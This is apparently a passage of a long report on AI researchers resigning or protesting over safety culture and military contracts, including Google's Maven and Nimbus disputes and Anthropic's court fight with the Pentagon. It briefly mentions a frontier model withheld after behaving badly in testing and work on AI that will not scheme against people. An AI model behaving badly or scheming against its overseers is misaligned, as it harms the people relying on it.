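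A claim can also spread because it is already popular. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this an availability cascade. People who keep hearing a claim find it more plausible and repeat it, so others hear it more often too. This can happen to a true claim as easily as to a false one. Lichtenberg therefore warns against treating the size of Coxon's audience as evidence that he was more credible than Sharma or Hinton.

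Forlini complained that Coxon frightened people without telling them what to do. This is partly unfair, because Coxon had mentioned agreements between companies and a possible ban, and he told TIME that he wanted the leading companies, at a minimum, to agree not to accelerate recursive self-improvement. But only companies and governments can do these things. Coxon gave ordinary readers no bill to support or candidate to vote for, which probably made it harder to turn their alarm into pressure.

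### David Robinson's complaint about OpenAI's culture

During his three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. On 3 October 2026, he wrote in the Atlantic that he had quit because OpenAI's culture was broken.

Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) describes as releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. He wanted safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation, with more safety research before anyone develops a more capable system. Trial and error is a sensible way to improve a product while its failures are small enough to repair. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he argued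 failures are inevitable under this approach and the stakes grow as models become more capable.

Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices", and did not accuse anyone of bad faith. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) sums up his complaint as about culture rather than a missing rule. That is a serious charge from someone who helped to write the rules. If he is right, a company can follow its own framework carefully and still move too fast, because managers hurrying towards the next launch decide how much evidence is enough.

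OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It had scrapped Astra 6.1 five days before Robinson's essay appeared, which gives the claim some support. But the reply did not address his main objection, because a company that trains a model, finds that it behaves badly and then withholds it is still learning by trial and error. The Hugging Face break-in showed that withholding a model from the market does not always prevent harm.

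Robinson gave up more than Coxon did. OpenAI lost someone who could have argued over the wording of its next safety report, and the report's readers lost an author willing to say the company was not being careful enough. In return, the public learned what Robinson thought of the process behind the previous 12 reports. This was useful because outsiders normally see only the finished versions.

### Yoshua Bengio asks safety staff to leave

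Five days after Robinson's essay, Yoshua Bengio asked others to follow. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, addressed researchers who had trained with him or learned from his work. He began by admitting that he had long played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and that he had greatly underestimated the field's progress until ChatGPT came out.

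Bengio wrote that he did not judge people who stay, and conceded that they have "real reasons to continue", especially their access to far more information and resources than the public has. He asked them to consider honestly whether they wanted to belong to an effort that may be pushing humanity towards the brink. He concluded more bluntly that it was time for anyone who truly puts safety first to leave.

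He reached it by arguing that the access achieves too little. In his view, safety work inside the companies does not slow the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the argument for winning the race, whether against China or between American companies, because he thinks none of these companies, and neither country, is prepared to build AI safely. If he is right, a worried employee gains little by helping the most careful company win.

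In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that aims to build AI that will not scheme against people and will respect their safety instructions. He reported that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to it, and that it needed "time, and people like you". He was recruiting, so he had an interest in persuading researchers to leave. But LawZero also strengthens the case for leaving, because a researcher who moves there continues to work on safety.

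The offer has limits. If a researcher costs $1 million a year including computing power (an invented figure), $200 million would pay for 40 people for five years. LawZero's researchers cannot inspect OpenAI's next model before its release unless OpenAI lets them. Some safety work, such as designing a new kind of model, moves easily between employers, but people can monitor OpenAI's own agents only at OpenAI or with its permission.

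A bigger difficulty with Bengio's appeal is that the people most likely to answer it are safety staff, whose departure removes relatively little capabilities work. Their departure would slow a company only if it could not release models without them. OpenAI's testers did delay Astra, and their results stopped Astra 6.1. If the testers left, OpenAI might be unable to show that its next model was safe and so hold it back, or it might test the model less thoroughly and release it anyway. The appeal looks much better in the first case, but competition between the companies makes the second seem more likely, at least until governments require tests that an understaffed company could not pass.

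An appeal to capabilities researchers would avoid this problem, and Bengio's reasoning applies more strongly to them. But fewer would probably respond because many of them are less worried, though Coxon was an exception.

Safety staff at the companies don't seem to have answered Bengio in any detail in public, but others had defended staying before he wrote. In *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked at OpenAI / Anthropic / Deepmind worked on safety?*, an earlier online forum discussion, one contributor thought it good for some safety researchers to have access to what happens inside the leading companies, possibly even in a largely ceremonial role. Bengio accepts that access is valuable but disagrees that anyone can do enough with it.

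### Do departures weaken safety teams?

In Hirschman's example of the declining school, the parents who leave first are the ones who would have complained most. The same thing can happen in a safety team. Suppose ten people put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%. The average is 15%. If the two most worried people resign, the average falls to about 6%, although nobody has changed their mind.

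Whether this matters depends on how the team makes decisions. The middle estimate is 5% both before and after the resignations, so a majority vote might come out the same way. But someone who thinks a launch has a 60% chance of ending in disaster will spend evenings looking for flaws and object loudly in meetings. A team that relies on one stubborn person to delay a launch can lose most of its caution when that person resigns.

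OpenAI's experience in 2024 fits this worry. After Leike and Sutskever left, the company disbanded the Superalignment team. Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AGI had left by August. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* records that John Schulman, who led alignment work, left that month for Anthropic, and that Lilian Weng, who led safety, left in November and later joined the start-up Thinking Machines. Schulman moved there too. OpenAI lost two experienced people, but both stayed in the industry.

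Departures can also prompt more departures. Rosie Campbell, another OpenAI safety researcher, resigned late in 2024. According to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*, she was troubled by changes in OpenAI's culture since many key people left, and expected to do more for safety from outside the company.

But resignations may be a symptom of a weak safety team as well as a cause. Leike complained that his team had been short of computing power while he led it. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* found that people in this wave of departures often cited changes in culture and a lack of investment in safety. If managers had already stopped listening, Leike gave up much less influence by leaving than his job title suggests. Critics of resignation tend to assume that a worried employee has influence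 to lose, but the employee is often better placed to judge. A useful check is whether managers have changed any decision in the past year because the employee objected.

Successors do not always care less about safety. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left after the company placed its safety teams under a research executive. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reported that this was the second such move in less than two years, and that Saachi Jain had taken over temporarily. That September, Jain explained why OpenAI would not release Astra 6.1, although critics could reasonably have expected the reorganization to weaken the safety team. The break-in at Hugging Face may have mattered more than who held the job, but the case is still a counterexample to the claim that the next person will approve everything.

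Resigning also uses up the threat to resign. Thirty specialists who threaten to resign together unless their company changes course have more bargaining power than thirty who leave separately over two years. A single resignation can still help colleagues who stay, because it makes their threats more believable.

### What changed afterwards

Kokotajlo's departure led to the clearest change inside a company, when OpenAI stopped threatening to take away departing employees' shares. That was far easier for OpenAI than slowing down would have been. Later in the month that Leike resigned, OpenAI set up a board committee on safety, with Altman as a member. The committee may have been a response to Leike's criticism, but OpenAI did not bring back his team.

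A few weeks after Coxon resigned, Altman and Amodei gave speeches to the UN Security Council. Bengio observed that their speeches were very similar to his own, and he also complained that the chief executives were not acting like people who believed they had a choice. Coxon may have made it easier for them to defend a slowdown to investors and colleagues, but there is no direct evidence that he changed any decision at either company.

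The resignation did not stop Anthropic from going public, the decision with the most money at stake. Nolan reported the day after the resignation that the company was preparing to sell its shares to the public. The sale went ahead ten weeks later, despite David Sacks's call for a delay, and was the largest initial public offering on record.

Public attention lasted longer than critics of dramatic resignations might have predicted. A week after Coxon's post, TIME published *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), about the industry's alarm and "the struggle to turn warnings into action". A month after the post, Robinson's resignation was international news and Bengio was quoting Coxon at length. Still, public interest that builds in a day can fade almost as quickly, and a bill or a treaty takes years.

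Some people who resign keep working on the same problem. Kokotajlo started the AI Futures Project, which published a widely read forecast called *AI 2027*, and he helped to organise the 2024 letter on employees' right to warn. Coxon told TIME that Kokotajlo's example had inspired him and that he hoped to help people picture what the world will look like, though he did not yet know how.

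## Employee protest over military contracts, 2018 to 2026

Coxon wanted a whole industry to change course, but employees who object to a military contract usually ask their company only to drop one customer or rule out one use of its technology. Many of them would happily go on building everything else. A company can agree without giving up its main business, so collective pressure should be most likely to work here. Companies have given in, at least in part, several times since 2018, but the armed forces concerned have usually found another supplier.

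### Project Maven

By 2017 American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, so the Pentagon set up Project Maven to have software review the footage first. People labelled objects such as vehicles and buildings in a large set of images, and engineers used the labels to train a model to find similar objects in new footage. The model marked these objects for an analyst to interpret.

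Google helped to build software that finds vehicles in drone footage, under a military contract that most of its staff learned about only in early 2018. The company called the work "non-offensive". Objectors replied that the software could easily help someone decide what to bomb. About 4,000 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, which began: "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They wanted him to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned.

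Nine engineers in Google's cloud division also told their managers that they would not build an "air gap", a way of keeping a customer's data on computers physically cut off from other networks. Google needed the feature to compete for classified contracts. That June, Bloomberg reported that Google had postponed it. This selective refusal by people whom Google would have struggled to replace worked for a while, but Google now sells air-gapped services to governments.

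On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran the cloud division, told staff that Google would not renew the Maven contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later Pichai published Google's AI Principles, which included a promise not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violate international norms. He said Google would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The protesters had got most of what they asked for within about three months.

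The concession cost Google little revenue. Greene told staff the contract was worth $9 million. Internal emails obtained by The Intercept suggested it might grow to $250 million a year, but even that would have been less than 0.2% of the company's revenue in 2018. In October, Google withdrew from the bidding for a larger contract, a Pentagon cloud deal worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles, but also that it lacked some of the certifications it needed, so it might not have won the contract anyway.

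Work on Maven continued without Google's engineers. In March 2019 The Intercept reported that another company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service. Palantir became the main contractor, and by 2025 the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on its Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. An American officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that Maven had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. In March 2026 the Washington Post reported that Maven had come to rely on Anthropic's Claude, and that American forces had used the system to suggest targets in Iran.

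The protest by Google's staff failed to prevent the Pentagon from using AI to find targets. It may have delayed Maven while the Pentagon changed suppliers, though nobody has published a good estimate of how long the change took. The staff certainly kept their own labour out of the project, as many of them had asked.

### When objectors can change jobs

Microsoft tried to settle the matter before its employees protested. In October 2018 its president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company would keep selling to the US military and that employees who objected could look for other work within Microsoft. A month later the company won a $480 million contract to supply the army with a version of HoloLens, a headset that overlays digital images on what the wearer sees.

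In February 2019 a group of employees published a letter asking Microsoft to cancel the contract and stop developing weapons. They said Smith's offer was no use to people who didn't know how the company would use their work. Some engineers had spent years on HoloLens believing it would help architects and surgeons. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, refused, saying Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected. The contract went ahead, and in 2025 Anduril, a weapons company, took it over.

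The letter identified a weakness in selective refusal that matters even more for frontier AI. An engineer could stay off Maven because it was separate software with its own team. Someone who improves Gemini, Google's main AI model, improves it for both hospitals and armies. That person can decline to adapt the model for a military customer, but can avoid contributing to its military use only by giving up work on the model.

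### Google removes its weapons pledge

Google's pledge lasted almost seven years, during which the company rebuilt its military business. In December 2022 it became one of four suppliers sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue, which included weapons. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, said that countries were competing to lead in AI and that democracies should win. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to build AI that, among other things, "supports national security". In its new principles Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but does not rule out any particular use. That July Google was one of four companies to receive Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each, and in December Gemini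 became the first model on GenAI.mil, a platform for Pentagon staff.

No protest on the scale of 2018 followed. Google had reacted to the Maven revolt by cracking down on internal communication, which left staff with fewer ways to organise. An interviewee told Fortune (2026) that the company closed many of its mailing lists and its internal social network. Employees had treated the pledge as the lasting gain from 2018, but executives could withdraw it once they no longer expected a revolt.

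### Project Nimbus

Google's most bitter dispute with its staff concerned Israel. Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal signed in 2021, Google and Amazon build data centres in Israel and provide cloud services to its public bodies. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), the contract forbids either company from shutting down its services in Israel or denying them to particular government entities. Google has said that the work is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads". That may accurately describe how Google expects Israel to use the services, but the contract's terms would make it hard for Google to refuse them to the Israeli army.

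In October 2021 more than 90 Google employees and 300 Amazon employees published an anonymous letter asking both companies to pull out of Project Nimbus, their cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. The campaign grew after the war in Gaza began in 2023. On 16 April 2024 protesters occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, and said they would not leave until the company ended the contract. Police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and, according to the campaign group No Tech for Apartheid, about 50 within a week. The group said that some of them had only been standing nearby, while Google said it had confirmed that everyone it dismissed took part in the disruption. Google kept the contract, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the office was no place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

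When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders secured a commitment that the military would not use the lab's technology. In May 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking its leaders to investigate military use of Google's cloud, cut off military users' access to DeepMind's technology, and set up a body to prevent such use in future. In August, TIME reported that the signatories had received no meaningful response.

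Google had more to lose from ending Nimbus than from ending Maven, because Nimbus was a far larger deal and pulling out would have meant breaking a contract instead of letting one expire. It also had less to fear from its employees. The 2024 protesters were a small, easily identified minority, and Google had laid off 12,000 people the year before, so a threat to leave was less alarming than in 2018. By firing protesters, Google also showed other employees that they could lose their jobs for joining a sit-in.

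### Microsoft cuts off an Israeli unit

Protesters at Microsoft suffered the same punishments but achieved part of their aim. The group No Azure for Apartheid, named after Microsoft's cloud service, wanted the company to end all its contracts with the Israeli military and government. Microsoft dismissed two of the organisers in October 2024 after they held a vigil for Palestinians at its headquarters. In April 2025 two engineers interrupted the company's fiftieth-anniversary celebrations, and both soon lost their jobs. A month later Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

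On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that an Israeli intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was storing vast numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The reporters relied partly on leaked documents and sources inside Microsoft. Microsoft ordered a second review. Later that month protesters set up a camp on its campus and occupied Smith's office, and Microsoft dismissed several more employees.

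On 25 September Smith announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, so it had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Other Israeli contracts, including one for cybersecurity, continued. The Guardian's sources said the unit had already moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands and planned to transfer them to Amazon.

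The press deserves most of the credit for Microsoft's decision. Protesters had campaigned for well over a year without success, and the company acted seven weeks after the Guardian published specific evidence of a use that Microsoft's own rules forbade. Employees may have helped by talking to reporters and keeping the subject embarrassing for the company. Still, supplying evidence of a breach of existing rules probably achieved more than asking for new ones. Google's staff would find this harder to copy because the Nimbus contract restricts Google's power to withdraw services.

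### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet selling to armed forces when Google's staff opposed Maven. OpenAI prohibited military use of its models until January 2024, when it deleted "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses. By the end of that year it was working with Anduril on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic first sold through contractors. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 Anthropic won its own agreement for up to $200 million.

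Anthropic relaxed its usual rules for these customers, who could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It kept two red lines. Customers could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which kill without a human decision. Anthropic had to trust customers to keep their promises to respect these limits, because it had no technical means of enforcing them. It couldn't read the Pentagon's instructions to Claude, and it couldn't alter a model or switch it off after delivery.

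In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to let it use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services must permit "any lawful use".

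Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's worries "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label intended to keep hostile suppliers out of military systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

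Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence.

Emil Michael, the official who negotiated for the Pentagon, gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum. He feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he also cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, that January. Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon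 had misunderstood, and Amodei had assured officials before the designation that the company did not object to how they had used Claude.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

While Anthropic faced its deadline, the Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Some employees of the two companies published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for mass domestic surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. They argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, and that this would work only if nobody knew where the others stood.

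Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), published on the day of the deadline, counted more than 200 signatures. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. The highest published figure, in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, is almost a thousand, about a quarter of the number who signed the Maven letter, even though the signatures came from two companies.

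Other groups made similar demands. More than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had already expressed support for Anthropic's position. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* reports that they wanted Google to adopt the same two red lines for Gemini. Worker groups asked Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's terms and disclose their contracts with immigration agencies, in a joint statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*.

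The employees correctly saw that one company's refusal would achieve little if another accepted, but they could not bind their executives to a joint refusal. They also gave no sign that they would leave if their own company signed, so its leaders had little reason to fear the consequences.

### OpenAI makes its own deal

OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. According to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026), the agreement came just after the government punished Anthropic. Earlier that week, Sam Altman had said publicly that OpenAI shared Anthropic's opposition to autonomous weapons. According to a summary of The Atlantic's reporting by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, he was already negotiating with the Pentagon by then, and nearly 100 OpenAI employees had signed the letter supporting Anthropic's red lines.

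OpenAI's contract let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but the company said it had kept three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no automated high-stakes decisions about people. OpenAI said it would run the models only on its own cloud systems, with its own safeguards, and keep staff with security clearance involved. It argued that these measures gave better protection than a contractual ban alone. Anthropic's inability to see how the Pentagon used Claude lends some support to this argument.

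Critics noticed how much the safeguards depended on existing law. The contract language that OpenAI published banned directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it could narrow the ban without asking OpenAI. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards were "safety theater", and Fortune (2026) reported that he called some of Altman's public statements "straight up lies".

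Within days Altman conceded that the announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording to the deal that barred the intentional use of OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, and excluded intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency unless the two sides agreed on a further change. Employees, customers and the press had criticised the deal, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to staff. The concession brought the text closer to what the letter's signatories wanted on surveillance, but OpenAI made no comparable change on weapons.

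Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned on 7 March. She accepted that AI has a role in national security, but thought OpenAI had given too little thought to surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight and killing without human authorisation. She also thought the company had announced its military contract before defining the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out both practices and provided a workable route to responsible military use. The contract remained in place after she resigned.

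### The employees' brief and the two court cases

Anthropic sued on 9 March. The same day, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Jeff Dean, filed an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders to a lawsuit offer a court their views. They warned that punishing a leading AI company would damage American competitiveness, as reported in *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic* (Zeff, 2026). All signed in a personal capacity. In *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*, one signatory, Irpan (2026), considered the dispute one of the more important stories in the world and noted that Microsoft had filed a separate brief as a company.

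It was unusual for staff to defend a competitor in court, particularly when one of their employers had just taken its place. The brief asked for much less than the open letter had, because a judge could accept all of it without requiring OpenAI or Google to refuse anything.

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to fight in two courts:

| | Procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
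|---|---|---|
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Early ruling | Judge blocked the measures, 26 March | Court refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one, 25 September |

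In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She relied heavily on the government's own words and conduct. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract, writing "I think we are very close here", which was hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic was a dangerous saboteur. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin struck down the designation and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so even a complete victory would not have obliged it to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms.

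The Washington court saw the risks differently. In April, during a war, it declined to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the military obtains vital technology. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists more than a dozen briefs supporting Anthropic there, from the employees, former military leaders, Catholic theologians and 149 former judges. The majority still ruled for the Pentagon in September, holding that a supplier's motives don't matter under the 2018 law. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't rely on an old one for ever. The judges found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not to punish it for its opinions.

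Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targeted deliberate, deceptive subversion and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Her warning matters to employees as well as companies. In 2018 Google's staff asked their employer to give up a small contract, but if the September ruling stands, staff who want a red line are asking their employer to risk being excluded from the Pentagon's entire supply chain. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated its losses in the billions of dollars.

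On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects them to agree, because the full court has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still unresolved in late November.

### Who supplies the Pentagon now

Anthropic continued to do some work for the government despite the dispute. It briefed officials on its Mythos model in the spring, and press reports cited in Lin's ruling said that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it. But other companies took over the business Anthropic lost. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight suppliers for AI on classified networks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) names Google as one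 of them. The others were OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Oracle, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection.

A collective refusal would have been hard to achieve with so many companies on that list. If each of eight companies had an independent 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all eight would refuse is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The Pentagon would probably still have found at least one willing supplier.

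Google's agreement permits "any lawful government purpose", but provides that the Pentagon should not use the models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. The limit on surveillance is weaker than Anthropic's, which ruled out mass domestic surveillance even with human oversight. By early May around a thousand employees had signed a letter to management opposing military uses of Google's AI, a Google DeepMind researcher told Fortune. In June a Google director resigned over the Pentagon contracts, declaring that "Google management has lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026).

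Two researchers left Google DeepMind in October. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak for military and classified work and for developing superintelligence safely. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's interviews, reports that Kirsch thought Google could not control or veto the Pentagon's use of its AI and seemed to know little about it. Google replied that it reviews all its public-sector contracts under the same process and gives staff safe ways to raise concerns.

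The other, Sofia Liguori, had worked there for three years. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stressed that she left because of existing military contracts, not fear of an AI apocalypse. Her team looked for beneficial uses of AI, and she was working on ways to make electricity grids waste less energy. But she felt hypocritical talking about such projects while nobody mentioned Nimbus, and came to describe her work as "building the nice face of the devil". Selective refusal would not have helped her, because she had no military project to refuse and already had the kind of job an objector might ask to move to.

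Liguori told the BBC that, in principle, her contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life, but she spoke anyway. By early November, according to Breese, Liguori had helped force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff. OpenAI had made much the same concession after Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024. Both companies continued the work that former employees were now freer to criticise.

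## Is it wrong to build AI for armed forces?

Sofia Liguori left Google over its military contracts, but many people in AI think helping a democracy defend itself is among the most useful things they could do. Some of this disagreement disappears once people say which military work they mean.

### Four kinds of military use

Armed forces use AI for at least four kinds of work, which differ mainly in how much a person decides before somebody dies.

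| Use | What the AI does | Who decides to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics | Plans supplies, repairs and transport | People elsewhere in the organisation |
| Intelligence analysis | Finds patterns in images, messages and reports | A person, later and usually with other evidence |
| Target selection | Proposes and ranks targets, and matches them with weapons | A person who approves the proposal |
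| Autonomous weapons | Choose targets and attack them | Nobody, once someone has launched the weapon |

The boundaries are less clear in practice. Software that schedules lorries may be used to send blankets or shells, and intelligence analysts can end up selecting targets without changing jobs. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes how the US military plans air strikes. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a "no strike" list of buildings such as schools. A specialist matches targets with available weapons, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of hitting them. Planners turn the database into a war plan. Operations staff then use the plan to write orders for individual units, so an analyst who adds a building to the database may never learn that a pilot bombed it.

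The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. That includes some old equipment, such as naval guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that people still can't agree on what the term means. Newer autonomous weapons target people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a swarm of ten drones that hit a field near Bakhmut in Ukraine about two years earlier and killed at least two soldiers. They were probably the first people killed by fully autonomous drones.

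### What AI researchers object to

Researchers also distinguish between these uses. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In September and October 2019, 524 of them answered at least some of the survey's questions. Of those asked, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, while 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools and 6% work on military logistics.

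Each person judged two of the three uses, so each figure is based on at most about 350 answers. The response rate was 17%, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. But the survey also asked about emigration plans and forecasts of AI progress, so few people are likely to have answered it just to condemn weapons.

Thirty-one per cent of respondents said they would resign, or threaten to, if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25 per cent said they would speak out publicly. This is easier to say than to do. Few of the Google employees who signed the letter against Project Maven resigned, although Maven was not an autonomous weapon.

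A 2022 report by the research organisation RAND found no unbridgeable divide between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon. About a third of the software engineers surveyed at three large technology companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. The survey took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which made some engineers more sympathetic to defence work.

Executives seem keener. Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed business decision-makers at AI companies for his doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*. They saw the US Defense Department as an attractive customer despite its cumbersome contracting rules. Bowne is a lawyer in the US armed forces, and his thesis is about how the department can attract more suppliers. The companies' engineers may not share their leaders' views. None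 of this research covers the frontier AI companies' recent Pentagon contracts, so it is a poor guide to what their staff think now.

### Who is responsible for what a general model does?

A company that makes missile guidance systems knows what they are for. A military can use a general AI model for tasks as different as drafting supply orders and summarising intercepted messages, so the model's developer can plausibly claim to be more like a steelmaker, who isn't to blame for every gun made from their steel.

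That defence works for some uses. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports that Anthropic revealed an adversary linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target American naval forces. Anthropic should try to prevent such uses, but it didn't sell Claude for them. It did sell Claude to the Pentagon for intelligence analysis and operational planning, and could foresee that some of those plans would be for air strikes.

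A developer also becomes more responsible as it adapts a model to a military task. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of documents about the deals that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage", for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The Pentagon could give them test data and briefings on its missions, and hoped they would refine their models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. A later amendment lets OpenAI's engineers work at "combatant commands", the headquarters that run American wars, which would involve the company more closely in the use of its product than a steelmaker is in the use of a gun.

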